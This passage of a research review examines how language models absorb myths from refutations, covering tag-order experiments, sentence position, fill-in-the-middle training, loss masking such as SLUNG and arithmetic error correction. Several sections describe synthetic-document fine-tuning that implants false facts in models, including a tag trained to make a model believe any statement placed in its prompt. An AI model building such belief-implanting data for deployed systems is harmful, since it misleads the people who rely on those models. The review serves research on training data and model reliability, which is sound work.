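| Alias, tag, entity | "Humans do not use only ten percent" | Yes |
| Alias, entity, tag | "Humans use only ten percent. False." | No |
| Any order with the entity before the alias | None | No, and the model rarely gave the right entity |

The reversal curse would predict the poor results in the last row, because the test goes from alias to entity and the definitions went from entity to alias. The row above it matters more here because the alias comes before the entity, as the test requires, yet the tag at the end made no detectable difference to how much the model absorbed.

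A simple explanation is that when the tag comes last, the causal mask hides it while the model predicts "Cleopatra", so that prediction trains the model in the same way whichever tag follows.

A later tag was not always powerless. The researchers also asked questions like those in the training set, such as what "xyz" did for a living. On these, the tag did affect absorption in the alias, entity, tag order. The effect was weaker than when the entity came last, but over 20 runs it was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸). The gradients that flow back from later predictions, which Wu and colleagues measured, are one possible explanation. (The entity, alias, tag order also showed an apparent effect on these questions, but the researchers suspect a different mechanism, because the tag had made no significant difference in the first stage.)

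The result suggests that, in a refutation, a verdict after the claim does less to limit absorption than a frame before it. This may not hold for real refutations, because the model had to learn what the tags meant during the experiment, whereas "False" already has a meaning from pretraining, which could make a late verdict more effective. A definition is also only a few words long and, unlike a real fact-check, contains no evidence.

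A further test suggests that a label can affect what a model absorbs without leaving a retrievable trace. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect the tag from an alias's definition in the model's hidden states while the model answered questions about that alias. The classifier succeeded when the definition had put the alias before the tag but failed when the tag came first, even though the tag affected absorption in both cases. This failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing. But a model trained on refutations that call a claim a myth before stating it might likewise absorb the claim less and still be unable to recall later that anyone had called it a myth.

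### "False" tags in human memory

Some psychologists describe human memory for myths in similar terms. In *Sometimes busting myths can backfire* (Science News, 2016), Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol explains that people remember a myth as a statement with a separate "false" tag, which may fade while the statement remains. The article reports an experiment in which Christina Peter and Thomas Koch had 335 volunteers read a text about a new home test for bowel cancer that labelled eight statements as fact or myth and explained why. Volunteers who had paid attention only to the language were more likely to remember myths as facts than facts as myths, and this tendency was stronger after five days. Those who had formed an opinion while reading made half as many errors.

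The experiment put each label right beside its statement and didn't compare orders, so it can't show whether people should read the myth or the correction first. The comparison with models also fails because a person can reconsider a claim after reading the verdict, whereas a model predicts the claim without access to a verdict that comes later. A model's memory doesn't fade over five days either, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it further. It would lose a "false" tag only if that training weakened the verdict more than the claim.

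### Early and late sentences

Where a statement appears in a document can also affect how easily a model recalls it. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on invented biographies and Wikipedia articles about recent films, together with questions and answers about some of these documents. They then moved the first sentence of every document, unchanged, to a later position and retrained. The retrained models were much worse at answering questions about that sentence. Larger models, up to 70 billion weights, did better overall but showed the same decline.

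Given all the preceding text, the models predicted the documents almost perfectly, including the later sentences. But when the researchers measured perplexity on the moved sentence without the text that had preceded it in training, it was higher the later the sentence had appeared in the document. The models had apparently learned to produce the sentence only as a continuation of that particular text, which a user's question doesn't supply. Training for twice as long mostly helped with the first sentence.

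A myth in a refutation's opening sentence is therefore in the best position for recall, and the correct account further down is in a worse one. Putting the fact first reverses this, which is a strong advantage that the single-token comparison missed. The push towards "ten" may be larger when the myth contradicts what came before, but the model learns it after a longer and more specific prefix, so it is less likely to carry over to an ordinary question. The experiments don't show which effect is greater. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same refutations, one with the myth first and the other with the fact first, and then ask both open questions.

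The effect probably matters less for a famous myth. The Wikipedia documents in these experiments mostly stated each fact once, in fixed wording, and the models trained on them about 100 times. A claim like the ten-percent myth appears in thousands of documents, early in some and late in others, and so does its correction. The experiments more closely resemble the case of a rumour with three fact-checks that all follow the same template.

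Saito and colleagues greatly reduced the decline by replacing some of the model's input words with random ones, so that it couldn't rely on the exact preceding text. They left the words to be predicted unchanged. With this change, the 70-billion-weight model lost less than two percentage points from first position to last. Used on refutations, though, the method could do harm, because some of the replaced words would be "myth" or "not", and the model would then train on the claim without its frame intact. More generally, a method that makes learning depend less on the preceding text will also weaken the connection between the myth and its frame.

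### Putting the verdict first during training

Developers can reorder text before a model trains on it. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes training on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names in their normal order. If a fact-check states a claim and then labels it "False", the backward copy puts "False" before the claim. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. They also did better on standard tasks than standard models trained on the same data.

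Fill-in-the-middle training, already used to help models edit text and code, is a gentler way to put the correction before the myth. A program cuts a span out of a document and moves it to the end, with markers to show where it came from, so that the model learns to fill the gap. Take "Claim: Humans use only ten percent of their brains. Rating: False." If the program moves "ten percent of their brains", the model reads "Claim: Humans use only", a marker for the gap, and "Rating: False" before it has to predict "ten". The model still works from left to right, but the verdict is now in the prefix, just as a frame would be. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* that transforming a large share of the training data this way did not harm a model's ordinary left-to-right ability, and they recommended it as the default.

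Whether a refutation's correction ends up before the myth depends on where the cuts fall. *Meet in the Middle* (2023) criticises the method because the cuts are arbitrary and a model is trained on only one or a few of the many possible ways to divide each document. The fact-check above has 11 words, so there are 66 ways to place two cuts. In 30 of them (45%), "ten" is in the span that moves and "False" stays behind. This is much less likely in a long article. If the myth comes 5% of the way through and the first denial at 10%, one cut has to fall before the myth and the other between the myth and the denial, which happens about 0.5% of the time with random cuts.

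Experiments on the reversal curse suggest that such reordering can work when it does place the verdict first. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3, a left-to-right model, on facts preceded by a copy of the same fact with some words hidden. When the hidden words included the name that a reversed question would ask for, the model correctly answered 45% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 16.7% of those about nonsense words. When that name was never hidden, it answered none correctly. The test questions had no markers or hidden words, so what the model learned from the unusual format carried over to ordinary prompts.

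In the same experiments, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's hidden states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored the reverse as a separate fact, unconnected to the first. (The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two could still be connected in a more complicated way.) A model that learns to predict "ten" after "False" may therefore still predict "ten" after "Humans use only".

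The arithmetic of the 1,000 passages supports the same conclusion. If a developer picks half of all the documents at random and moves the relevant span in each, refutations and plain passages leave the ordinary left-to-right data at the same rate. The myth still follows the plain prefix in 35.5% of the remaining passages, so its best probability there doesn't change. To lower that probability, the developer would have to single out the refutations. Moving the myth after the verdict in half of them, and leaving the plain passages alone, would reduce it to 0.25.

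## Whether training can teach a model to discount text marked as false

A developer can identify a myth as false for the model by moving the verdict in front of it. A model might also learn from ordinary training that claims introduced by "It is a myth that" don't help predict text elsewhere. Web pages use this phrase about the brain, vaccines, sharks and Napoleon's height, and many other pages on the same subjects state the facts plainly. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings gave little protection against plausible false claims, but their models usually trained on one claim at a time, with almost no plain passages about its subject. Their result may not carry over to pretraining if implicit meta-learning lets a model learn from one set of documents how much to rely on a kind of text, then apply this while training on another set.

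### A reliable tag and an unreliable one

Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the same artificial definitions they used to test word order. They took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, such as their birth date, occupation and nationality. In most of the questions, they replaced the person's name with a meaningless alias, so a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". A separate document contained the tagged definition linking "xyz" to Cleopatra.

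In the first stage, definitions for a quarter of the people had the reliable tag and always agreed with the answers, while definitions for another quarter had the unreliable tag and never agreed with them. An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers describe someone who lived in the United Kingdom. No document stated which tag was trustworthy, so the model could learn this only by connecting a definition in one document with questions in others.

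The second stage consisted of new definitions with no questions. Both tags now came with definitions that the test would count as correct, so the tag was the only systematic difference between them. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better over 20 runs if the alias's definition had the reliable tag. The gap was small for questions like those in the first stage and much larger when the question asked directly for the person's name.

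This result is important for refutations because it shows that a model can predict the words of two claims equally well and still be more likely to answer questions as if one of them were true. Within each stage, the model's losses on the two kinds of definition were almost identical, so it had learned to predict "Cleopatra" equally well after either tag. The tags made a difference only when the model had to use a definition to answer a question.

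The second stage also had no questions to get right, so the model gained no reward there for discounting the unreliable tag. The argument from the lowest loss left open whether already knowing a frame would protect a model against a new rumour. Here, what the model learned in one round of training changed what it absorbed in the next, even though nothing in the new data encouraged this.

### How strong the discount was

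The model absorbed some of the false definitions, even though doing so could hurt its predictions on the training questions. After the first stage, it answered questions slightly worse for aliases with a false definition than for aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the likely reason is simple association between words that occur close together. Refutations of the brain myth also put "ten percent" and "brains" close together.

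Another test used imperfectly reliable tags. When a tag was right only half the time, it had no effect, and the model favoured whichever definitions agreed with the questions. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they outweighed the evidence about the particular alias, and the model learned false definitions with the generally reliable tag better than true ones with the generally unreliable tag.

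This could backfire with a fact-checking site. Most of what Snopes publishes agrees with other careful sources, so a model that learned to absorb more from its pages might also absorb more of the myths quoted there. The discount would help only if the model based it on the refutation surrounding a claim, not on who published it. The experiment had one tag per definition, so it could not test what happens when a reliable source quotes an unreliable claim.

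One result doesn't fit the simple account. In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a new tag that had no track record, and the model was better at giving the names behind these aliases than behind those with the reliable tag. The researchers have no explanation for this. When they mixed the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. In both versions it still did worse with the unreliable tag than with the reliable one, and for refutations, whether the model learns to discount unreliable text matters more than whether it learns to trust reliable text.

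One variant of the experiment came closest to natural language by replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not". It skipped the first stage, so the model had only what it had learned about these words in pretraining. The model absorbed the "is" definitions more than the "is not" definitions when the test question asked directly who an alias stood for, but there was no detectable difference when the question was indirect, such as one about the person's country.

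### Model size and batch size

Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Current models are much larger, which is encouraging, but the growth may be due more to factual knowledge than to skill at judging sources. A model can detect that a definition is unreliable only if it has learned facts such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom, and small models may not have learned enough of them.

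The effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of documents that contribute to each update, and effectively disappeared when each batch contained almost the whole dataset. It's unclear whether the effect would also disappear in large models, which developers pretrain with very large batches. Those batches are still a tiny share of the pretraining collection, and the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents in a batch or their share of the dataset matters. The models trained with large batches also did worse on every kind of question, so they may have learned less overall.

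The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models, in a network trained on images of digits, and in a small language model trained from scratch on definitions that linked aliases to whole numbers. The last of these is the closest to pretraining, but the effect there was weak, and an artificial language of aliases and numbers is very different from web text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list the use of toy data among their main limitations.

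### Two explanations

One explanation is that the first stage changes how an update on a definition affects the answers to questions. Suppose the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition. To a first approximation, the loss on a related question changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{definition}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{question}}$$

Learning the definition also improves the answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly without answering any better. So two definitions can have the same training loss but very different effects on the answer. The product in this formula plays the same role as the similarity *K* in Ren's account of how learning spreads between prefixes.

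The researchers measured these directions for definitions the model had not yet trained on. After the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the gradients of their questions than were those of definitions with the unreliable tag. This held for both the product above and the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The distance between the gradients was the same for both tags or slightly greater for the reliable tag, probably because the gradients for that tag were longer.

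The measurement confirms that the tag changes how far an update spreads, but it does not explain why. Training in small batches is known to favour weights for which the gradients of different examples agree, and the researchers suspect this produced the alignment. The effect was weaker at large batch sizes, which fits that idea, but performance also fell overall, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from that test.

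The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model stores both kinds of definition and learns to consult only the reliable kind when it answers. Their classifier could not detect a tag at the front of a definition, or even tell whether the alias had ever had a definition. The model is therefore unlikely to look up the tag when it answers and decide whether to trust the definition. A simpler form of retrieval remains possible, in which the model looks only where it stored the reliable definitions and finds nothing useful for the rest.

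The explanations have different consequences for refutations. If training on a refutation never connects the myth to ordinary questions, later training has little to bring back. If the model has stored the myth but doesn't normally use it, a different prompt or further fine-tuning might make it available again.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that the model infers because it would explain the answers in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the tags come to mean something like "this statement is true" and "this statement is false". They add that no one would have predicted their result from this interpretation, since nothing in the loss requires a model to apply that meaning to new definitions.

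### Sources, styles and the rest of the text

Real documents have publishers and styles rather than random tags. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models already absorb facts from some styles more than others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces and two employers. They presented each set in five differently worded biographies, using one style for the first set and another for the second, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all of them. They then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the first style's version of a fact.

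| Styles compared | Preference for the first style |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was no smaller when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching style. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

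Li and colleagues propose that models favour the kinds of text that agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they put the name of a made-up newspaper at the start of biographies of invented people, and made one group of newspapers right more often than the other. For some of these people, they added biographies with no named source, most of which agreed with the more accurate group. For the others, the model saw only one version from each group, with no other evidence of which was right.

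When the unsourced biographies agreed equally often with both groups of sources, the model showed almost no preference between the groups. When they agreed with one group nine times as often as the other, the model also preferred that group's version of the people for whom there was no other evidence. It did so even when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

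The unsourced biographies served the same purpose as the plain passages in the earlier examples. The model could learn from them which source was right, and what it learned about some people carried over to others. The web contains the same kind of evidence about "It is a myth that", since plain passages on thousands of subjects tend to contradict the claims that follow the phrase.

This may also help explain why the warnings in synthetic documents had so little effect. If agreement with other text is the main sign of reliability, 40,000 documents containing the same story look very reliable, even if each one begins with a warning.

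The same hypothesis predicts problems where most of the text on a subject is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could seem well supported because they are widespread. A frame such as "myth" reduces this danger when it is used across many subjects, because the model can learn what it implies from subjects where few people believe the myths. Preferences learned in pretraining are also easy to overturn. When Li and colleagues supplied unsourced biographies that agreed with the novels by nine to one, the preference for newspapers reversed.

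None of this evidence comes from a controlled pretraining experiment. Li and colleagues note that they lacked the resources to pretrain models on selected data, so they based their explanation of where the models' existing preferences came from on fine-tuning.

### False statements with nothing to mark them

Despite their name, the continued-pretraining experiments by Churina and colleagues differed from ordinary pretraining. Their mixtures of true and false texts contained only material about the 52 chosen facts, and a run covered at most about 12 million tokens. Both versions of a fact also appeared in the same range of styles, so a model could not use style to tell which was true.

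When the two answers appear equally often and no cue separates them, the lowest possible loss on the choice between them is 0.69 nats. A reliable label on every false text would reduce that minimum to zero, so training would strongly reward a model for using the label. The experiment therefore provides a baseline for a test directly relevant to refutations, which would use the same mixtures with a label before every false statement and test questions without labels.

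The models' false answers spread beyond the wording of the training texts, which suggests that such a label would have to prevent more than verbatim repetition. Early in training, a model could defend a false answer with an invented reason, such as helium having four protons. The models also came to answer correctly less often in Russian, although there they were more often unclear than definitely wrong. Their preferences tended to change suddenly after long periods of stability.

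Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, whereas Slocum and colleagues found egregious falsehoods the hardest to implant. The two results may be compatible, because calling a tiger the fastest animal gets a familiar fact wrong but conflicts with little else the model has learned. The ten-percent myth is more like inverse-cube gravity, because if it were true, much of what the model has learned about brain scans and strokes would be wrong.

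Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, while scores on TruthfulQA and a test of alignment mostly stayed about the same. Training on one set of falsehoods did not generally make the models more willing to endorse popular misconceptions.

### One tag and ten thousand facts

If a frame gets its strength from being used on many subjects, training on more varied claims should make a model apply it more readily to new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues could not show this with the small transformers they trained on English sentences, because each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests the effect of variety directly, although its tag is meant to do the opposite of a refuting frame.

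In that study, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model to believe any statement placed inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. For each of many false statements, they generated hundreds of documents and put the statement, inside the tag, before each one. They computed the loss on the document but not on the tag. They then gave the model new false statements in the tag and counted the answers that relied on a statement without mentioning where it came from.

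On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B model, 0.65 after training on 100 false facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Adding more documents about the same facts helped much less. In a separate test with 40 facts, the rate on new facts rose only from 0.21 with one document per fact to 0.32 with 500. Applying a tag to more subjects seems to help a model generalise its meaning more than repeating it on any one subject. Common refuting phrases cover many subjects in pretraining, unlike the warnings on documents about a single claim.

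Training examples without the tag also mattered. A model trained only on the tagged documents scored 0.56 on a measure of how far false beliefs leaked into prompts with no tag, compared with 0.10 for models trained in the usual way on one false fact each. To reduce this leakage, Sutradhar and Roger added chats in which the original model answered ordinary requests with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant. These chats made up only 5.6% of the examples in their main mixture. With this addition and a low learning rate, the model's belief in the false facts stayed at its original level when the tag was absent, but it rose at both of the higher learning rates they tried.

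The added chats contained no corrections of the false facts. The earlier example of 1,000 passages suggested that a model needs plain passages on the same subject to learn that a myth belongs only after its frame. This result suggests that untagged text on other subjects can partly teach this, as long as the tag covers enough subjects.

One reason not to equate the tag with "It is a myth that" is that the tag contains the false fact itself, so the model can copy it from the prompt and storing it is less necessary. A refuting frame precedes a claim without revealing its content. The original model also agreed with many of the tagged statements while citing the prompt as its source, so part of what it learned was to stop citing the prompt. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, belief after training reached about 0.9, but the rate of belief without mention of the prompt as the source never exceeded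 0.2.

Training also didn't fully separate tagged from untagged text. The researchers decoded the model's hidden states and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. For false statements in untagged prompts, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Training had weakened this sign of falsity outside the tag as well as inside it, even though the answers to untagged questions looked much the same.

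*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning models on data in which fact-checked false claims make up 5–10% of the tokens, with each claim marked as false and paired with the correct information. The variety of claims should help the model learn what the label means. But a model trained this way might become more accurate because of the corrections alone, so a fair test would compare it with a model trained on the same corrections without the false claims.

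### What models know about fiction

Novels offer a natural test on a much larger scale. They assert thousands of false things, usually with no warning in the text, and the loss trains a model to predict every word. If learning to predict an assertion led a model to present it as true, models should describe Hogwarts as a real school.

A language model can learn to predict large numbers of false assertions and still reject them. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words. The original Qwen3-8B gave well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts, Gotham and Darth Vader, an average probability of 0.002 of being real, and gave real counterparts, such as Eton College and Baltimore, an average of 0.994.

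The model may have learned that Hogwarts is fictional from plain statements in encyclopedias, reviews and interviews with the author. A question about whether Hogwarts is real resembles those texts more than it resembles a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, so the model could answer it correctly without having discounted anything while training on the novels.

Invented names provide a partial check, since no text describes them as fictional. Sutradhar and Roger made up names such as "orrenite" for a mineral and the "Ondari River", and tested models before and after training on false documents. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes statements from published fiction, which models have probably seen in training, from synthetic ones, which they haven't.

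| Model | Probability that well-known fiction is real | Probability that invented things are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.063 | 0.343 |
| Trained on many facts with the tag | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The invented names scored almost as low as the famous fictional ones in the original model, so a low score doesn't require an explicit statement that something is fictional, and unfamiliarity may be enough. But after training on confident documents about a false fact, the models scored the invented names much higher, while their scores for well-known fiction changed little. This fits the reply, because the models had already been trained on text saying that Hogwarts is fictional, but had only a lack of evidence about orrenite.

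Evidence that models discount fiction by its style alone is weaker. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the model favoured newspapers over novels, which suggests some discounting, but it still favoured the novel's version of a fact more than a third of the time. It also learned from novels and social media posts about equally well, which would be odd if it had learned that novels in particular describe things that never happened. However, the texts were short biographies with phrases like "Once upon a time", and a full-length novel has many more signs that it is fiction.

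*FictionalQA* (2025) reports that training on invented documents alone made models better at multiple-choice questions about their contents, and that larger models improved more. This shows that the models learned the stories, but not that they believed them, since a reader who knows a story is fiction can also answer questions about its plot. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) comes closer to a controlled pretraining comparison. It describes two versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, each trained on two billion words of English, with fiction in only one version's training data. The comparison measures how well each version predicts words in Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't measure belief either.

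Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support the view that refutations spread myths, because it means that statements in some documents can stop a model from treating as true what it learns to predict in others. Reviews can do this for novels, and refutations can do it for posts by people who believe a myth. But a refutation usually has to state the claim, while a review can mention Hogwarts without repeating the plot as fact. A famous series also has thousands of reviews and articles about it, while a new rumour may have only three fact-checks.

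An experiment could separate the two accounts by pretraining small models on invented novels and varying how many other documents identify the events as fictional. If models rejected the events without any such documents, they would have to be relying on the novels' own style. If they needed dozens, a few fact-checks would probably not protect a model from a rumour stated as fact on many other pages.

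## What happens when the myth's words are left out of the loss

A developer doesn't have to wait for a model to learn which claims to discount. If the harm comes from rewarding the model for predicting the myth's words, the developer can leave those words in the text and take the reward away. Wang and colleagues developed a method of this kind, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), for text that a model should recognise but not write, such as insults. A classifier gives each token a label *l*, which is 1 if the model should not learn to write the token and 0 otherwise. The loss of a text is then

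$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[(1-l_t)\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + l_t\, f(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where *x<sub><t</sub>* is the prefix. Unmarked tokens keep the ordinary next-token loss, and the function *f* sets the loss on marked ones. In the masked version, *f* is zero. A marked token adds nothing to the loss, but the model still reads it when predicting later tokens. In the unlikelihood version, *f* is log(1 − *p*), so the loss grows as the model gives the marked token a higher probability.

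### The fact-check, token by token

Suppose a developer marks "ten percent of their brains" in the fact-check "Claim: Humans use only ten percent of their brains. Rating: False." For a marked token *c*, the unlikelihood term is −log(1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*), and its gradient on the logits is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p_c\, p_k}{1-p_c} \quad (k \neq c)$$

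Training therefore lowers the logit of the marked token and raises the logits of all the others. The table shows the gradient on the logit of each token in the text, calculated from invented probabilities. A negative gradient means training makes the token more likely.

| Token | Probability before training | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "ten" | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | +0.20 |
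| "percent" | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.90 |
| "of" | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.95 |
| "their" | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.90 |
| "brains" | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.95 |
| "False" | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Masking means the model is no longer directly trained to predict "ten", but it is still trained to predict "False" with the whole claim in its context. Gradients from the loss on "False" can still change how the model represents the masked words.

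The unlikelihood penalty is strongest on the words to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it pushes against "brains" almost five times as hard as against "ten". But making "brains" less likely does little to weaken the myth. Marking only "ten" would avoid this problem, but a program would have to find the one word that makes the claim false.

In the earlier example of 100 texts that begin "Humans use only", 30 assert the myth and 30 state it and then deny it. The table shows how each version would affect a fully trained model if the developer marked only the word "ten", and only in the refutations.

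| Treatment of the 30 refutations | Best probability for "ten" | How often the model would state the myth without denying it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 0.60 | 30% |
| Removed from the collection | 0.43 | 43% |
| "Ten" masked | 0.43 | 21% |
| Unlikelihood loss on "ten" | 0.30 | 15% |

Masking the myth lowers the probability of "ten" exactly as much as deleting the refutations would. But a model trained with masking also learns that half the texts containing the claim then deny it, so it leaves the myth uncorrected half as often as a model trained without the refutations. On this calculation, a developer worried about refutations should mask the myth in them rather than delete them.

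The case for the unlikelihood version is weaker when the refutation is frame-first. After "It is a myth that humans use only", "ten" is the right continuation, but the penalty trains the model not to give it. The model might then be unable to list common myths about the brain when asked. Masking leaves "ten" out of the loss, so the model's prediction there depends on what it has learned from other texts.

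### Recognising toxic text without writing it

To test SLUNG, Wang and colleagues took a nearly finished copy of OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion weights, and continued its pretraining on about 4 billion tokens. They replaced some of the original documents with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's training data. The Reddit documents came to about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total. A classifier scored each of their sentences, putting 97 million tokens in the "not toxic" group, 81 million in "possibly toxic" and 34 million in "definitely toxic".

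The masked version left both toxic groups out of the loss. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the doubtful ones had slightly harmed the model. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss and another on only the harmless sentences. They also tested the finished OLMo 1B, which had not been trained on any of the added text.

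The researchers measured generation and recognition separately. For generation, each model continued 2,000 prompts, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the continuations. For recognition, they trained probes on the model's hidden states to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

Both SLUNG versions recognised toxic comments better than the model trained on everything with the ordinary loss, and produced much less toxic text. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone didn't improve recognition, so the toxic ones had to be in the training text too. The pattern remained after further training to follow instructions.

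The researchers summarise the result as better recognition without more toxic output, which is slightly too strong for the masked version. The original OLMo had the lowest toxicity score, and in shorter runs with up to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model's score rose with the number of toxic tokens, though much less than with the ordinary loss.

The unlikelihood version also made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

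| Model | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
| --- | --- |
| Original OLMo 1B | 18.78 |
| Trained on harmless Reddit sentences only | 17.19 |
| All Reddit text, ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

The penalty applied to less than a sixth of the Reddit tokens, but the penalised model got only just over half the improvement that the masked version got from the same documents. Perplexity on OLMo's usual training text was almost identical for all the trained models, so the damage was mostly limited to text resembling the penalised sentences. A penalty on myths would be most likely to damage the model's predictions of accurate writing on the same subject.

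### Names the model reads but doesn't write

Toxicity is a property of wording, but a myth is a claim about the world, so a second experiment by Wang and colleagues is more relevant to myths. It tested what models learned about the subject of the masked words. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers to questions about invented authors, such as the crime writer Jaime Vasquez, and marked the authors' names. They then asked the questions and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

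| Model | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The masked model learned facts about people whose names it almost never wrote. When asked what Roshni Rahman was known for, it began its answer with "She". By analogy, a model that had read "ten percent" in refutations without being trained to predict those words might answer that people use nearly all of their brains, without repeating the myth. However, the masked model gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model trained with the ordinary loss. These scores are approximate, because the researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments against their own on only 15 replies, all from the model trained with the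 ordinary loss.

The masked model used names much less than the original OLMo did, although nothing penalised it for writing them. The original often copied the name from the question. In the fine-tuning text, every name was left out of the loss, so the model trained only on the other words, including pronouns. Making those words more likely makes names less likely. A developer who masked a myth only in refutations would see a weaker effect, because posts by believers would still train the model to predict it.

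### What a model can absorb by reading

The same result shows a limit of masking. The model connected the facts to the authors' names because the loss covered the words that followed those names. A model can likewise learn a masked myth from later words that support it, as Sutradhar and Roger's models did from the documents that followed each tagged statement.

In a refutation, most of the text after a claim argues against it, so this danger is smaller. It is greater in an article like Radford's for Snopes, where masking only "ten percent" in the quotation from Geller would leave the rest of his words in the loss. The developer would need to mask everything that assumes the claim is true, including any supposed evidence for it.

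In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used masking from the start of pretraining to try to keep models from learning medicine. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. One version masked the loss on medical tokens. Another also replaced those tokens with a single placeholder, so the model couldn't read them. Models trained with either method scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but about as well as an ordinary model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

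The two methods differed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical text. Judging by their figures for the largest models, the model with placeholders needed about four times as many tokens as the masked one to catch up with an ordinary model. Rathi and Radford had warned that a masked model might still form useful representations of the words it reads. The result fits that warning, but it doesn't show that the masked model had stored medical facts. The masked model may only have learned to process words such as "catheter", which the other model still had to learn.

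For a myth, some of this knowledge is desirable, since a model can't correct a claim it doesn't recognise. Later training on believers' posts might still bring the myth back quickly. Medicine is an imperfect comparison because masking nearly all the text about a subject leaves little to contradict what the model absorbs, whereas a masked refutation still trains the model on the correct account.

### Errors that the text takes back

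None of these experiments involved a false statement followed by a correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this in *Physics of Language Models*, using arithmetic word problems written by a program. Before each step of a solution, the program had a fixed chance of inserting the start of a wrong step, a calculation that needed numbers not yet known. A marker meaning "go back" came immediately after it, and then the solution continued. The researchers pretrained models on these texts with and without the loss on the wrong steps, keeping the number of training tokens the same.

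| Chance of an error before each step | Accuracy with the ordinary loss | Accuracy with errors masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.8% | (no errors to mask) |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Models trained on solutions with corrected errors were more accurate than models trained on perfect solutions, and masking the errors, which leaves them out of the loss, made little difference to accuracy. When the training data had an error rate of 20%, the model trained without masking wrote and then retracted fewer than 0.3 wrong steps per problem. At 50%, it wrote and retracted two to four per problem, and masking reduced that number.

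This is good evidence that a model can be trained to predict a mistake and its retraction without coming to rely on the mistake. However, the arithmetic errors were random, while the brain myth is one fixed phrase. Even when arithmetic errors were common, any particular wrong step could be less likely than a correct one, so a model that picked its most probable continuation would usually avoid the errors. But if "ten" has a probability of 0.60 after "Humans use only", a model that always picks the most likely word will write the myth every time. A model can also check an arithmetic step against the problem it has just read, while a bare claim about the brain comes with nothing to check it against.

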